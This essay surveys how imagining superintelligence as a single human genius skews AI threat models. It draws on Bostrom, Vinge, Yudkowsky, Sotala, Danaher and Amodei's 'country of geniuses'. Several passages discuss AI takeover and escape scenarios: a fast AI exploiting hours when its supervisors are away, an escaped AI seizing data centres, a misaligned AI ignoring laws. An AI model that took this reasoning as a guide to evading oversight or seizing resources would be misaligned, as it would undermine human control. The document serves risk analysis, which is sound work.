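# Picturing superintelligence as a human genius, and how the picture skews threat models

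## What the human-genius picture is and what it predicts

The human-genius picture is the habit of imagining a superhuman AI as a very intelligent person. People who think this way assume that the AI has human strengths and limits, works at a human pace and deals with others as a human would, but is more intelligent. Novelists and film-makers often do this, and so do some people who argue seriously about AI risk.

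Picturing superintelligence as a human genius matters for AI risk because researchers in the field use threat models, which describe who or what could do harm, by what means, and what stands in the way. A mistake about who or what could do harm also changes which means seem available and which defences seem good enough.

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits to something that may lack them, such as a storm, a god or a chess program. It is harder to tell whether the traits are absent in today's AI than in a storm. The best-known AI systems are language models, which first learn to predict text, most of it by human authors, and then are trained further to become useful. They may well have learned some human habits from that text. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company can run very many instances of the same model at once. An agent is an AI system that takes a series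 of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

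The usual word now is superintelligence, and the usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*: a superintelligence is any mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that proved theorems brilliantly but could not understand people would not qualify.

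Neither author's definition fixes how a mind gets over the bar. Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed while a friend drops a teacup. Bostrom says the cup would seem to drift towards the carpet for several hours, but a fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like a little over an hour to that mind. At a million times normal speed, a mind could do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

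A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. Leo and Pablo write in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Without that condition, a large company might count as a collective superintelligence.

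A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals.

A very smart person doesn't closely resemble any of the three forms. The speed form comes closest because its thinking is human in kind, but no person thinks that fast. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called this form "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He argued that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, might not produce a single human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. Vinge also remarked that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to be based on this weak version.

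The collective form of superintelligence is more like a company or a government than a person, and organisations behave quite unlike their members. They tend to move more slowly than the people in them, even when they plan better than any one employee could. The quality form is outside the human range by definition, so it may be unable to explain its ideas to human experts the way Einstein could explain relativity to other physicists.

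### What people come to expect

Someone who pictures superintelligence as a human genius has fairly definite expectations about how an AI could become dangerous. Five of these expectations matter for threat models, and they do not all err in the same direction.

In this picture, the machine is one individual. It is in one place and attends to one thing, so guards can watch it, lock it up or switch it off. That makes the danger look smaller than it would be with thousands of instances on computers in many countries. Authors have long relied on the same assumption. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, the science fiction writer describes how often they kill off a superintelligent character before it can do much, which spares them from imagining what it would have done. But the assumption can also inflate the danger, because a single mind can form a plan alone and keep it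 secret, while many instances might have to agree on a plan and carry it out without giving it away.

The individual also works at human pace, and here the error runs mostly towards complacency. Vinge asked readers to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly than they do have locked them in their homes. Over some years of their own time the prisoners would surely find a way out. For the masters, each of those years would last about half a minute. A safety plan in which a committee meets the next morning to discuss an odd result takes the human pace for granted. (For some steps the assumption is fair. Fast thinking does not hurry a chemical reaction or a building site.)

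In most stories, a genius gains power through charisma or a flash of insight. People who think of computers as charmless may conclude that a machine could never gain power, and so overlook duller routes, such as taking over work that people are glad to hand on. Other people assume a machine could settle everything with one speech or one invention, and so overrate the danger. Fiction encourages this second mistake. *Vinge law*, an online entry about writing very intelligent characters, notes that an author can simply declare that an idea which seems really good will work, whereas in real life far more can prevent it from working.

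The popular image of a genius also includes a temperament, either cold like a film robot or vain and contemptuous of lesser minds. Chiang notes that comic-book characters with oversized heads are usually villains. Imagining an AI as vain or resentful gives it a motive for attack that it may not have, which makes the danger look larger. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yet the supplement rejects the argument that AIs will turn on humanity out of anger at unpaid work, because nobody has shown that an intelligent machine must have the feelings behind revenge. Expecting such feelings can also falsely reassure people. Anyone watching for hatred or ambition will relax when a system shows neither, but the AI that the supplement warns about is merely indifferent to people.

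The human-genius picture also suggests that a superintelligence will be unworldly, as clever people are supposed to be. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), by Chiang's account generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence, has a boy genius who fails to see that a local clergyman is a threat to him, and who comes to grief. Defenders who count on a machine having a similar blind spot will feel safer than they are. The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine as gifted as a genius must also be as reliable as a sensible adult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI to make errors that few humans would make. Anyone who ignores those errors will overrate a machine's chances of carrying out a long and delicate plan, and may also miss the harm the errors do by themselves.

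### Why the picture comes so easily

Genius is the highest intelligence anyone has met. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point with two drawings in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. One is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is the whole scale as it appears in everyday life. On the other, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line runs on a long way to the right. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that minds fall on a single line at all.)

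Fiction writers have trouble portraying a superintelligence because they would have to be as smart as the character to know what it would really think. In the 1960s Vinge sent a story about a superintelligent character to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep such characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later formulated the problem as Vinge's Law, which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

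Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will probably win. Similarly, people who write threat models, like novelists, may have good reason to expect that a superintelligence would get its way and still be unable to write down the steps.

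Authors can fake a character's superior intelligence. *Vinge law* cites the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so speed is easier to portray than better thinking. That may be partly why Vinge kept finding the fast human mind in other people's speculations.

James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's verdict silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025). Harris argues that nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, yet people can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives, and a writer can likewise portray a greater mind through what it perceives and does. That seems right, but the works Harris finds believable portray human geniuses, which nobody disputed that authors could write. The hero of *Flowers for Algernon* rises to the top of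 existing human ability, and the improved people in *Gattaca* are better-looking, more disciplined versions of everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's early warning

Yudkowsky (2006) argued against this way of thinking in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His argument starts from evolution. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) has the full set, so natural selection can barely favor the adaptation. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has the genes for it. So human minds share most of their machinery, and people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place.

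None of this applies to a mind that evolution did not produce. Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills a tiny circle in one corner, and suggests that two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. This part of the argument fits current language models less well, because they learned from human writing and so are hardly random points on the map. Yudkowsky was writing long before they existed.

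Yudkowsky also claimed that people anthropomorphise without noticing, even when they know better, and cited *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996). Barrett and Keil told 15 university students about "Uncomp", a computer of the year 4093 with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth, no central processor, and the ability to do many things in many places at once. The students understood the description, with only one of them making a single mistake on a seven-question quiz. They then listened to short stories about Uncomp and said which of a series of statements the stories had contained. They were right 81.5% of the time on plain facts, but 49.1% of the time on statements that implied a human limit, such as doing one task at a time. The stories contained none of the statements implying a limit, so about half the time the students remembered a limit that the stories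 hadn't mentioned. Some recalled that Uncomp moved, which the description had ruled out.

Yudkowsky called this strong anthropomorphism, which slightly overstates the result. Random guessing would also have produced about 50%, the group was small, and Barrett and Keil thought the idea of Uncomp might have been too new and complicated for the students to apply. Still, people who had just passed a test on a strange mind failed to use what they knew once they heard a story about it, and many threat models are stories.

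Yudkowsky also warned in the chapter that people understand the word "intelligence" too narrowly. When they hear it, he wrote, "we think of Einstein, instead of humans". They recall the starving professor with an IQ of 160 and the billionaire with an IQ of 120, and conclude that intelligence is no match for money or guns. This overlooks that persuasion and strategy also happen in the brain, and that no chimpanzee runs a company. Picturing a political genius such as Bismarck instead of Einstein doesn't help, because both sit within one small dot on the range from amoeba to human. Yudkowsky concluded that people tremendously underestimate what AI could do, for good as well as for harm. But humans, unlike a single newcomer, also had many generations of accumulated tools and institutions behind them, and it is not obvious how much of their power the newcomer could get from intelligence alone.

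People disagree about what to do with the picture of superintelligence as a human genius. Some think it leaves out what digital minds can do, and some think it only needs to be multiplied into a country of geniuses. Others point out that smart people do not rule the world and expect no more of smart machines, and still others deny that machine intelligence has a human profile. They also disagree about whether an AI takeover (AI systems gaining control over human affairs that people cannot take back) would need charisma and persuasion, whether the threat is one mastermind or many copies, whether a superhuman system would share human blind spots or have its own, whether it would be cold and logical, and whether people can play a superintelligence in a wargame.

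## The view that the picture leaves out a digital mind's main advantages

An AI no smarter than the smartest person would still be software, so its owners could copy it, speed it up, or restart it from a saved good state, and it might learn to rewrite parts of itself. None of this is possible with a person. A threat model based on what a brilliant human would do may therefore leave out most of the danger, even if the AI never has an idea that a human genius couldn't have had. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) similarly complains that people who expect human-level AI soon focus on how smart one model will be and overlook collective advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ".

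Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the advantages of a digital mind (a mind that runs as software) into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. Sotala defines an advantage as anything that makes a mind better at achieving its goals, so allies and resources count as well as intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

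### What each advantage would be good for

The best-known item on Bostrom's list is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. But anything it does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, and many useful computations need far more.

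Signals inside a brain are slow too, at 120 metres a second or less. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. So a digital mind could keep growing by adding hardware and still work as a single mind.

Human working memory holds four or five items at a time. A machine with a larger working memory might grasp at once how the parts of a big program or a tax code fit together, while people have to work through them a few at a time. Bostrom also mentions reliability, since brains, unlike microprocessors, tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades.

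Sotala's group of self-improvement advantages begins with a digital mind's ability to test a change on a copy of itself for a long time and delete the copy if the change did harm. Better algorithms can also improve performance more than faster hardware does. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one benchmark for production planning improved by a factor of about 43 million, with faster hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000. A digital mind might also build itself new senses. Sotala borrows Yudkowsky's example of a "codic cortex" that would see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as people see that a blue object is blue in both yellow and red light.

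Self-editing could also ruin a mind. Sotala warns of wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that its goals only seem to be achieved. Afterwards, it may not want to undo the change.

The first advantage in the co-operation group is copying. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing skilled work, while a copy of a digital mind is ready as soon as there is hardware to run it. Copies with a shared goal might also avoid free riding, the temptation in any large group to leave the work to others because one member's effort hardly changes the result. They could also pass on skills directly. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

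Sotala uses "human handicaps" to mean the errors built into human thinking. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. They also lean towards beliefs that make them popular or win them allies. A digital mind might lack these faults, or have better ways to find them. For example, Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that copies of the same digital person could hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or gender, then compare their conclusions. This fourth group of advantages applies least well to language models, because they can pick up human errors from their training text.

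### How much a faster mind gets done

Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. At 100 times human speed, a mind does 700 days of thinking in a calendar week, or nearly two years' worth. If it needs no sleep, it can do 16,800 hours of work in that week, which would take a full-time employee more than eight years. If its supervisors go home at five and come back at nine the next morning, it has had the equivalent of over two months without supervision.

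Faster thinking helps most with work that needs only thought or quick computation, such as proving a theorem, reading everything about a subject, looking for flaws in software or preparing for a negotiation. It helps much less when the work has to wait for an experiment or a regulator. It also does little for long computations, because thinking faster doesn't make the chip run faster.

Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for programs split among many processors, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *n* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. Suppose a ten-week project is half thinking and half waiting for the laboratory. At 100 times human speed, the five weeks of thinking shrink to about eight hours, but the five weeks of waiting remain, so the project is only about twice as fast. If thinking makes up 90%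 of the job, the whole job is about nine times faster, and even at 99% it is only about fifty times faster.

In a direct contest, a small lead in speed can matter much more than these figures suggest. Gwern Branwen (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, gives the example of a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with the help of a high-speed camera. It sees which throw is coming and makes the one that beats it, so it needs no insight into its opponent. Likewise, a high-frequency trading firm that is a nanosecond faster than its rivals may win most of the trades. Some threats resemble these contests more than laboratory work. An attack on a computer network might be one of them, if the attacker can switch methods before the defenders understand the current one.

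It is harder to say whether any AI thinks 100 times faster than a person, and Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors doesn't settle the question. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimated how fast a language model could run on the chips of the time. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence. To run efficiently, a chip needs at least 100 microseconds for each multiplication. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. In the discussion below the post, 50 tokens are estimated to equal about 20 words, compared with perhaps one word a second for a quick typist.

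Special hardware has already exceeded that limit. Branwen cites a test in which a mid-sized model ran at 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, and expects that engineers could make models run much faster. But writing speed is a poor measure of how fast a model solves problems. Models often write out long chains of reasoning to reach an answer that an expert would see at once, so a system can write hundreds of times faster than a person and solve a hard problem only a little sooner. A factor of 100 seems fair for drafting text but is still a guess for research.

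### Which advantages AI systems had by late 2026

A company can load the same trained weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) onto as many machines as it can pay for, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original. Patel points out that this changes what is worth teaching. It would be absurd to put one employee through a doctorate in every relevant field, but a company can spread the cost of training an AI over thousands of copies.

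A digital mind can also work in parallel. Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second was for a single stream of text, and the same chips could handle many streams at once. Branwen describes a simple way to get better answers from this, in which ten small, fast copies work on the same problem and an eleventh picks the best result.

Patel observes that Llama-7B, a small model that was already old in 2025, contained more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. This breadth matters for threat models because a human plotter whose plan needs a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer usually has to recruit people, who can reveal the plan.

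Today's models also don't get tired. Their weights stay the same while they work, so the millionth user of the day gets the same model as the first. An instance's work can still get worse during a long job as its context (the text it can take into account at once) fills up, but someone can then start a fresh instance. Sotala described a similar method for uploads, which are human minds moved onto computers. Their owners could save a copy of an upload while it was rested and go back to it whenever the running one got tired.

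Fixed weights also mean that the model doesn't learn from its work. A talk by Asawa at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair distinguished three places where a system could keep what it has learned: its context, an external store of notes, or its weights. Products rely mainly on the first two, which can still give them memory across tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a chatbot recalls a user's name by looking it up, with no change to its weights.

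Recent tests suggest that this is a real handicap. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives AI systems series of tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. The tasks in each series share something that a system can discover by remembering earlier ones, such as a codebase's layout or an opponent's habits. The benchmark measures how much a system improves with experience, separately from its initial ability. Agents often overfitted, which roughly means that they mistook what they had just seen for the general rule. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of what happens after a system learns a new fact, such as whether it revises older beliefs that the fact has made wrong.

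Updating the weights during use is an imperfect remedy because new learning tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that this is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of more than 35 years ago. Agents also have fewer chances to learn than models in training. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) note in *CLaaS* that an agent at work meets each situation only once, because nobody can reset the real world and let it try again.

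Several groups are working on these problems. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, for example, proposes a way to retain new knowledge. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* still treated the basic questions as open, including how to integrate new skills safely. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a solution may be close. A threat model that assumes deployed AI never learns from experience could therefore soon be out of date.

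Merging what many copies have learned remains mostly hypothetical. Patel pictures a central AI chief executive that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs everything they learned, perhaps through direct changes to its weights. Patel was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. A slow version exists in Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers, but only when the company trains it on them. Copies can also read one another's notes, as colleagues do. Bostrom described copies that each gain the skills of all the others every hour, which would first require a solution to catastrophic forgetting.

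Reliable self-editing is even further off. The Oxford Martin Initiative warns that if a model learns something harmful during use, developers would have to modify its weights, which they don't know how to do reliably. A model modifying its own weights to improve itself would face the same difficulty. It could instead help design and train a successor, as human engineers do, which takes longer but doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

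### Einstein, the village idiot and the human range

Everything so far would apply even to a machine only as intelligent as a human genius. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that there is also a great deal of room above genius. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence because their brains are built so similarly. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by some minor genetic tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain has a much more distant design.

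Yudkowsky adds that even the best human brain is badly suited to science. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes its full concentration. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody has nearly that many.

When Yudkowsky showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have had different scales in mind. Einstein is very far from the average person in his contributions to physics, but not in the design of his brain.

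People often also conclude from this picture that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says that, for all anyone knows, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks this inference is wrong. A yard might be full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour can't expect to catch up with the fast ones soon, however similar the cars in the yard are. Human brains may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so at any time some people carry more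 of them than others. That would produce a spread of ability whether better brains were easy or hard to design.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that this range is wide. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

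The same group also looked at how long machines took to get from beginner level to beyond the best humans. Chess took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program played at about 800 on the Elo rating scale, a beginner's level, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, while the best human was rated 2851. Go took more than 30 years, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and English draughts took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020). For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level.

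Outside games the record is more mixed. Programs that diagnose an eye disease from photographs took around ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs that sort pictures into categories went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, between 2012 and 2015.

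These figures are good evidence against the overnight jump, at least for narrow skills, but they probably overstate how wide the human range is. A chess champion differs from a beginner in practice as well as talent, and a beginner can improve a lot through practice alone. A comment in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, another LessWrong discussion, cites a 1935 survey in which the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities that have a natural unit, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good. The timings also end in 2020, so they leave out the language models that have since moved through the human range in mathematics much faster than programs did in chess.

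The AI Impacts reply does not put a ceiling on machines either, and its main page explicitly leaves open how far intelligence could extend above the human level. By 2020 the best chess program was rated 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Humans and programs are rated in different pools of players, so the gap is approximate, but it is clearly large. Slate Star Codex even finds a wide human range worrying in one respect. If evolution could raise human intelligence so far above that of other animals in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up, and a machine that took decades to pass Einstein might not slow down afterwards.

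### Whether the advantages would be decisive

A long list of advantages doesn't by itself show that a digital mind would win. The philosopher John Danaher examined this inference in a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over humans the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and shows that two well-known arguments depend on it.

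Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines being better than people at every mental skill involved in designing machines. Another argument, for doom, has three premises: (1) if an entity is vastly more powerful than humanity and its goals conflict with humanity's, doom is likely to follow; (2) a greater-than-human AI is likely to be vastly more powerful than humanity; and (3) its goals are likely to conflict with humanity's. If the AI has no decisive advantage, the second premise fails, and a hostile AI would be no worse than a hostile person.

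Danaher found Sotala's case "reasonably powerful" but incomplete, because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. An AI could be far better than people at many things and still be unable to start an intelligence explosion or defeat humanity. Danaher also doubted that digital minds would co-operate perfectly, since some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't do so.

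That test is hard for the systems of late 2026. An explosion in which a mind keeps rewriting itself requires reliable self-editing, the advantage furthest from existing. Many fast copies doing ordinary AI research might produce the same result, though waiting for steps that can't be sped up would slow them down, as Amdahl's law describes. The argument for doom can be based more on advantages that already exist, since copies that never tire and know every trade could do an enormous amount of work for whoever directs them.

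But all of these advantages depend on chips. One commenter on Erdil's post argued that an escaped AI without access to large pools of specialised hardware would run so slowly "as to be effectively dead", because defenders would have faster AI systems to hunt it down. Another replied that this assumes the defending systems would exist, be clever enough to understand the escaped AI's tricks, and really be trying to stop it. The second commenter seems right that hardware alone wouldn't protect anyone, but the first has a point that the advantages initially belong to the owners of the data centres. A hostile AI would have to take over the data centres or be given them.

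A digital mind's advantages are less clear over organisations than over a lone genius. Sotala discusses the computer scientist James Bach's view that companies, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only make them more powerful. Sotala answers that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster or give them new mental modules, that it becomes less efficient as it grows, and that small interest groups can hijack its aims. However, organisations already have money, legal rights and the loyalty of their members, all of which a digital mind would have to acquire.

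A digital mind might have plenty of time to use its advantages. Sotala thought debates about AI focused too much on takeovers within hours or weeks. Digital minds could stay fairly weak for years, or keep one another in check, until a breakthrough in hardware or software upset the balance.

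## The view that a country of geniuses is the right picture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, deliberately pictures AI as many human geniuses rather than one. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase avoids two mistakes that come from imagining a lone genius, because a country can do many things at once and this one also works much faster than people do. Amodei's critics object to the picture of each inhabitant as still roughly a very clever person.

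### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and too loaded with associations from science fiction. He means a model that is probably similar in form to today's language models but smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could use everything a remote worker can, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

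The number of instances and their speed make this one genius comparable to a country. The computers that trained the model could run millions of instances of it, a number Amodei based on the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the lower speed, a million instances would do ten million years of human work in a year. They could work on separate jobs or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate".

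The speed was roughly that of 2024 AI systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. This is a generous estimate of speed on hard problems.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks such a country's achievements would fall somewhere between two extreme predictions, in a messy mixture that differs from field to field. He rejects both extremes. One is that the country would transform the world within seconds or days, because it would solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once. The other is that it would add very little, because progress has to wait for data from the real world or for society to change.

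Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to work out the mixture. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps, so the marginal return to pilots is low. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more a project achieves with extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. Amodei expects this return to become small when intelligence is very high, because something else will then limit progress.

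He lists five things that could do so. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow and animal experiments can take months. Another is a lack of data. Physicists, for example, may have several good theories and no way to choose between them until someone builds a bigger particle accelerator.

Some systems are also too complex to predict, however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times more precise by twenty.

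The fourth item on the list is human constraints, including laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. The last is the laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can get around.

All of these limits except the laws of physics can loosen with time. A country of geniuses might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or improve the clinical trial system. So Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them. Arena Magazine's sympathetic account of the essay emphasises that intelligence mostly means searching for answers. There is no reason to expect a powerful AI to know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor without searching for it.

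Amodei has worked in biology, and applies the idea there in most detail. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different groups of AI instances could pursue them at the same time.

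This is how Amodei arrives at his best-known forecast, that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean at least 100 years of progress per year. Extra researchers can run more projects in parallel without shortening the rounds of experiments each project needs, and one year might not leave time for the several rounds that fit into five.

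Even slow institutions can speed up when the results are good enough. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

### A country as a security threat

The 2024 essay was about the benefits of AI. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, uses the same picture to think about the dangers. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. All of them are far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and their country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. The adviser has to decide what to worry about.

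An adviser would first want to know what the country intends, and whether it could dominate the world with weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or manufacturing. Even if its people only followed orders, terrorists might hire some of them, or a dictator might turn out to control the whole country. A peaceful country could still put much of the world out of work, and its flood of new technology could be destabilising in ways nobody had planned. Amodei thinks a competent official would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

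The picture is useful here because governments already know how to ask about another country's aims, its abilities and who controls it, and they can start without a theory of machine minds. It also gives a quick answer to the objection that software can't act in the physical world. Amodei points out that the geniuses could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

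The picture works less well for the country's motives. Amodei warns that it isn't perfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". He imagines an AI that concludes it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players, or one that takes a moral argument about eating animals to a murderous extreme. An adviser who knows only human countries would have no experience of such motives, and would look for grievances, territorial claims or a ruling party.

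The geniuses in the picture also become less capable as it spreads. Fortune (2026) told its readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, but Amodei's geniuses were supposed to be much more capable than Nobel Prize winners.

### The Machine God

Amodei told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that there was no need for "the full Machine God", a mind far smarter than his geniuses, and that he wasn't sure it would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. He granted that the ceiling for intelligence is extremely high in chess and Go. But in the real world, he said, at some point you have to try things, and you have to comply with the laws on new medicines or get them changed. He found talk of using a moon's worth of computing to build an AI god a little sensationalistic.

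Later in the interview, Amodei gave a different reason. He said AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and found its own society. But he wanted to build systems that improve human society, and he said there is a maximum rate at which they can do so humanely.

That reason is about how fast AI ought to go, so a threat model can't rely on it. Amodei makes a similar assumption in the 2024 essay when he counts human constraints among the limits on intelligence. He notes that many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI (one with the aims its developers intended) wouldn't want to do them. A misaligned AI might be willing to, and although it would still have to wait for cells to grow, it wouldn't have to wait for ethics approval. So even if Amodei is right about everything else, his forecast for medicine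 underestimates how fast a hostile country of geniuses could work.

### The case that the picture stops too early

Amodei's critics mostly agree that something like his country of geniuses could exist soon, but they object that in his picture it hardly changes after that. The 2024 essay describes what AI at roughly that level would do in the five to ten years after it arrives, and doesn't explain why AI wouldn't become much smarter, faster and more numerous in the meantime. The January 2026 essay makes this omission harder to understand, because in it Amodei writes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that within one or two years a generation of AI may build the next one by itself. It isn't obvious why AI that designs its own successors would still be at roughly the same level ten years later.

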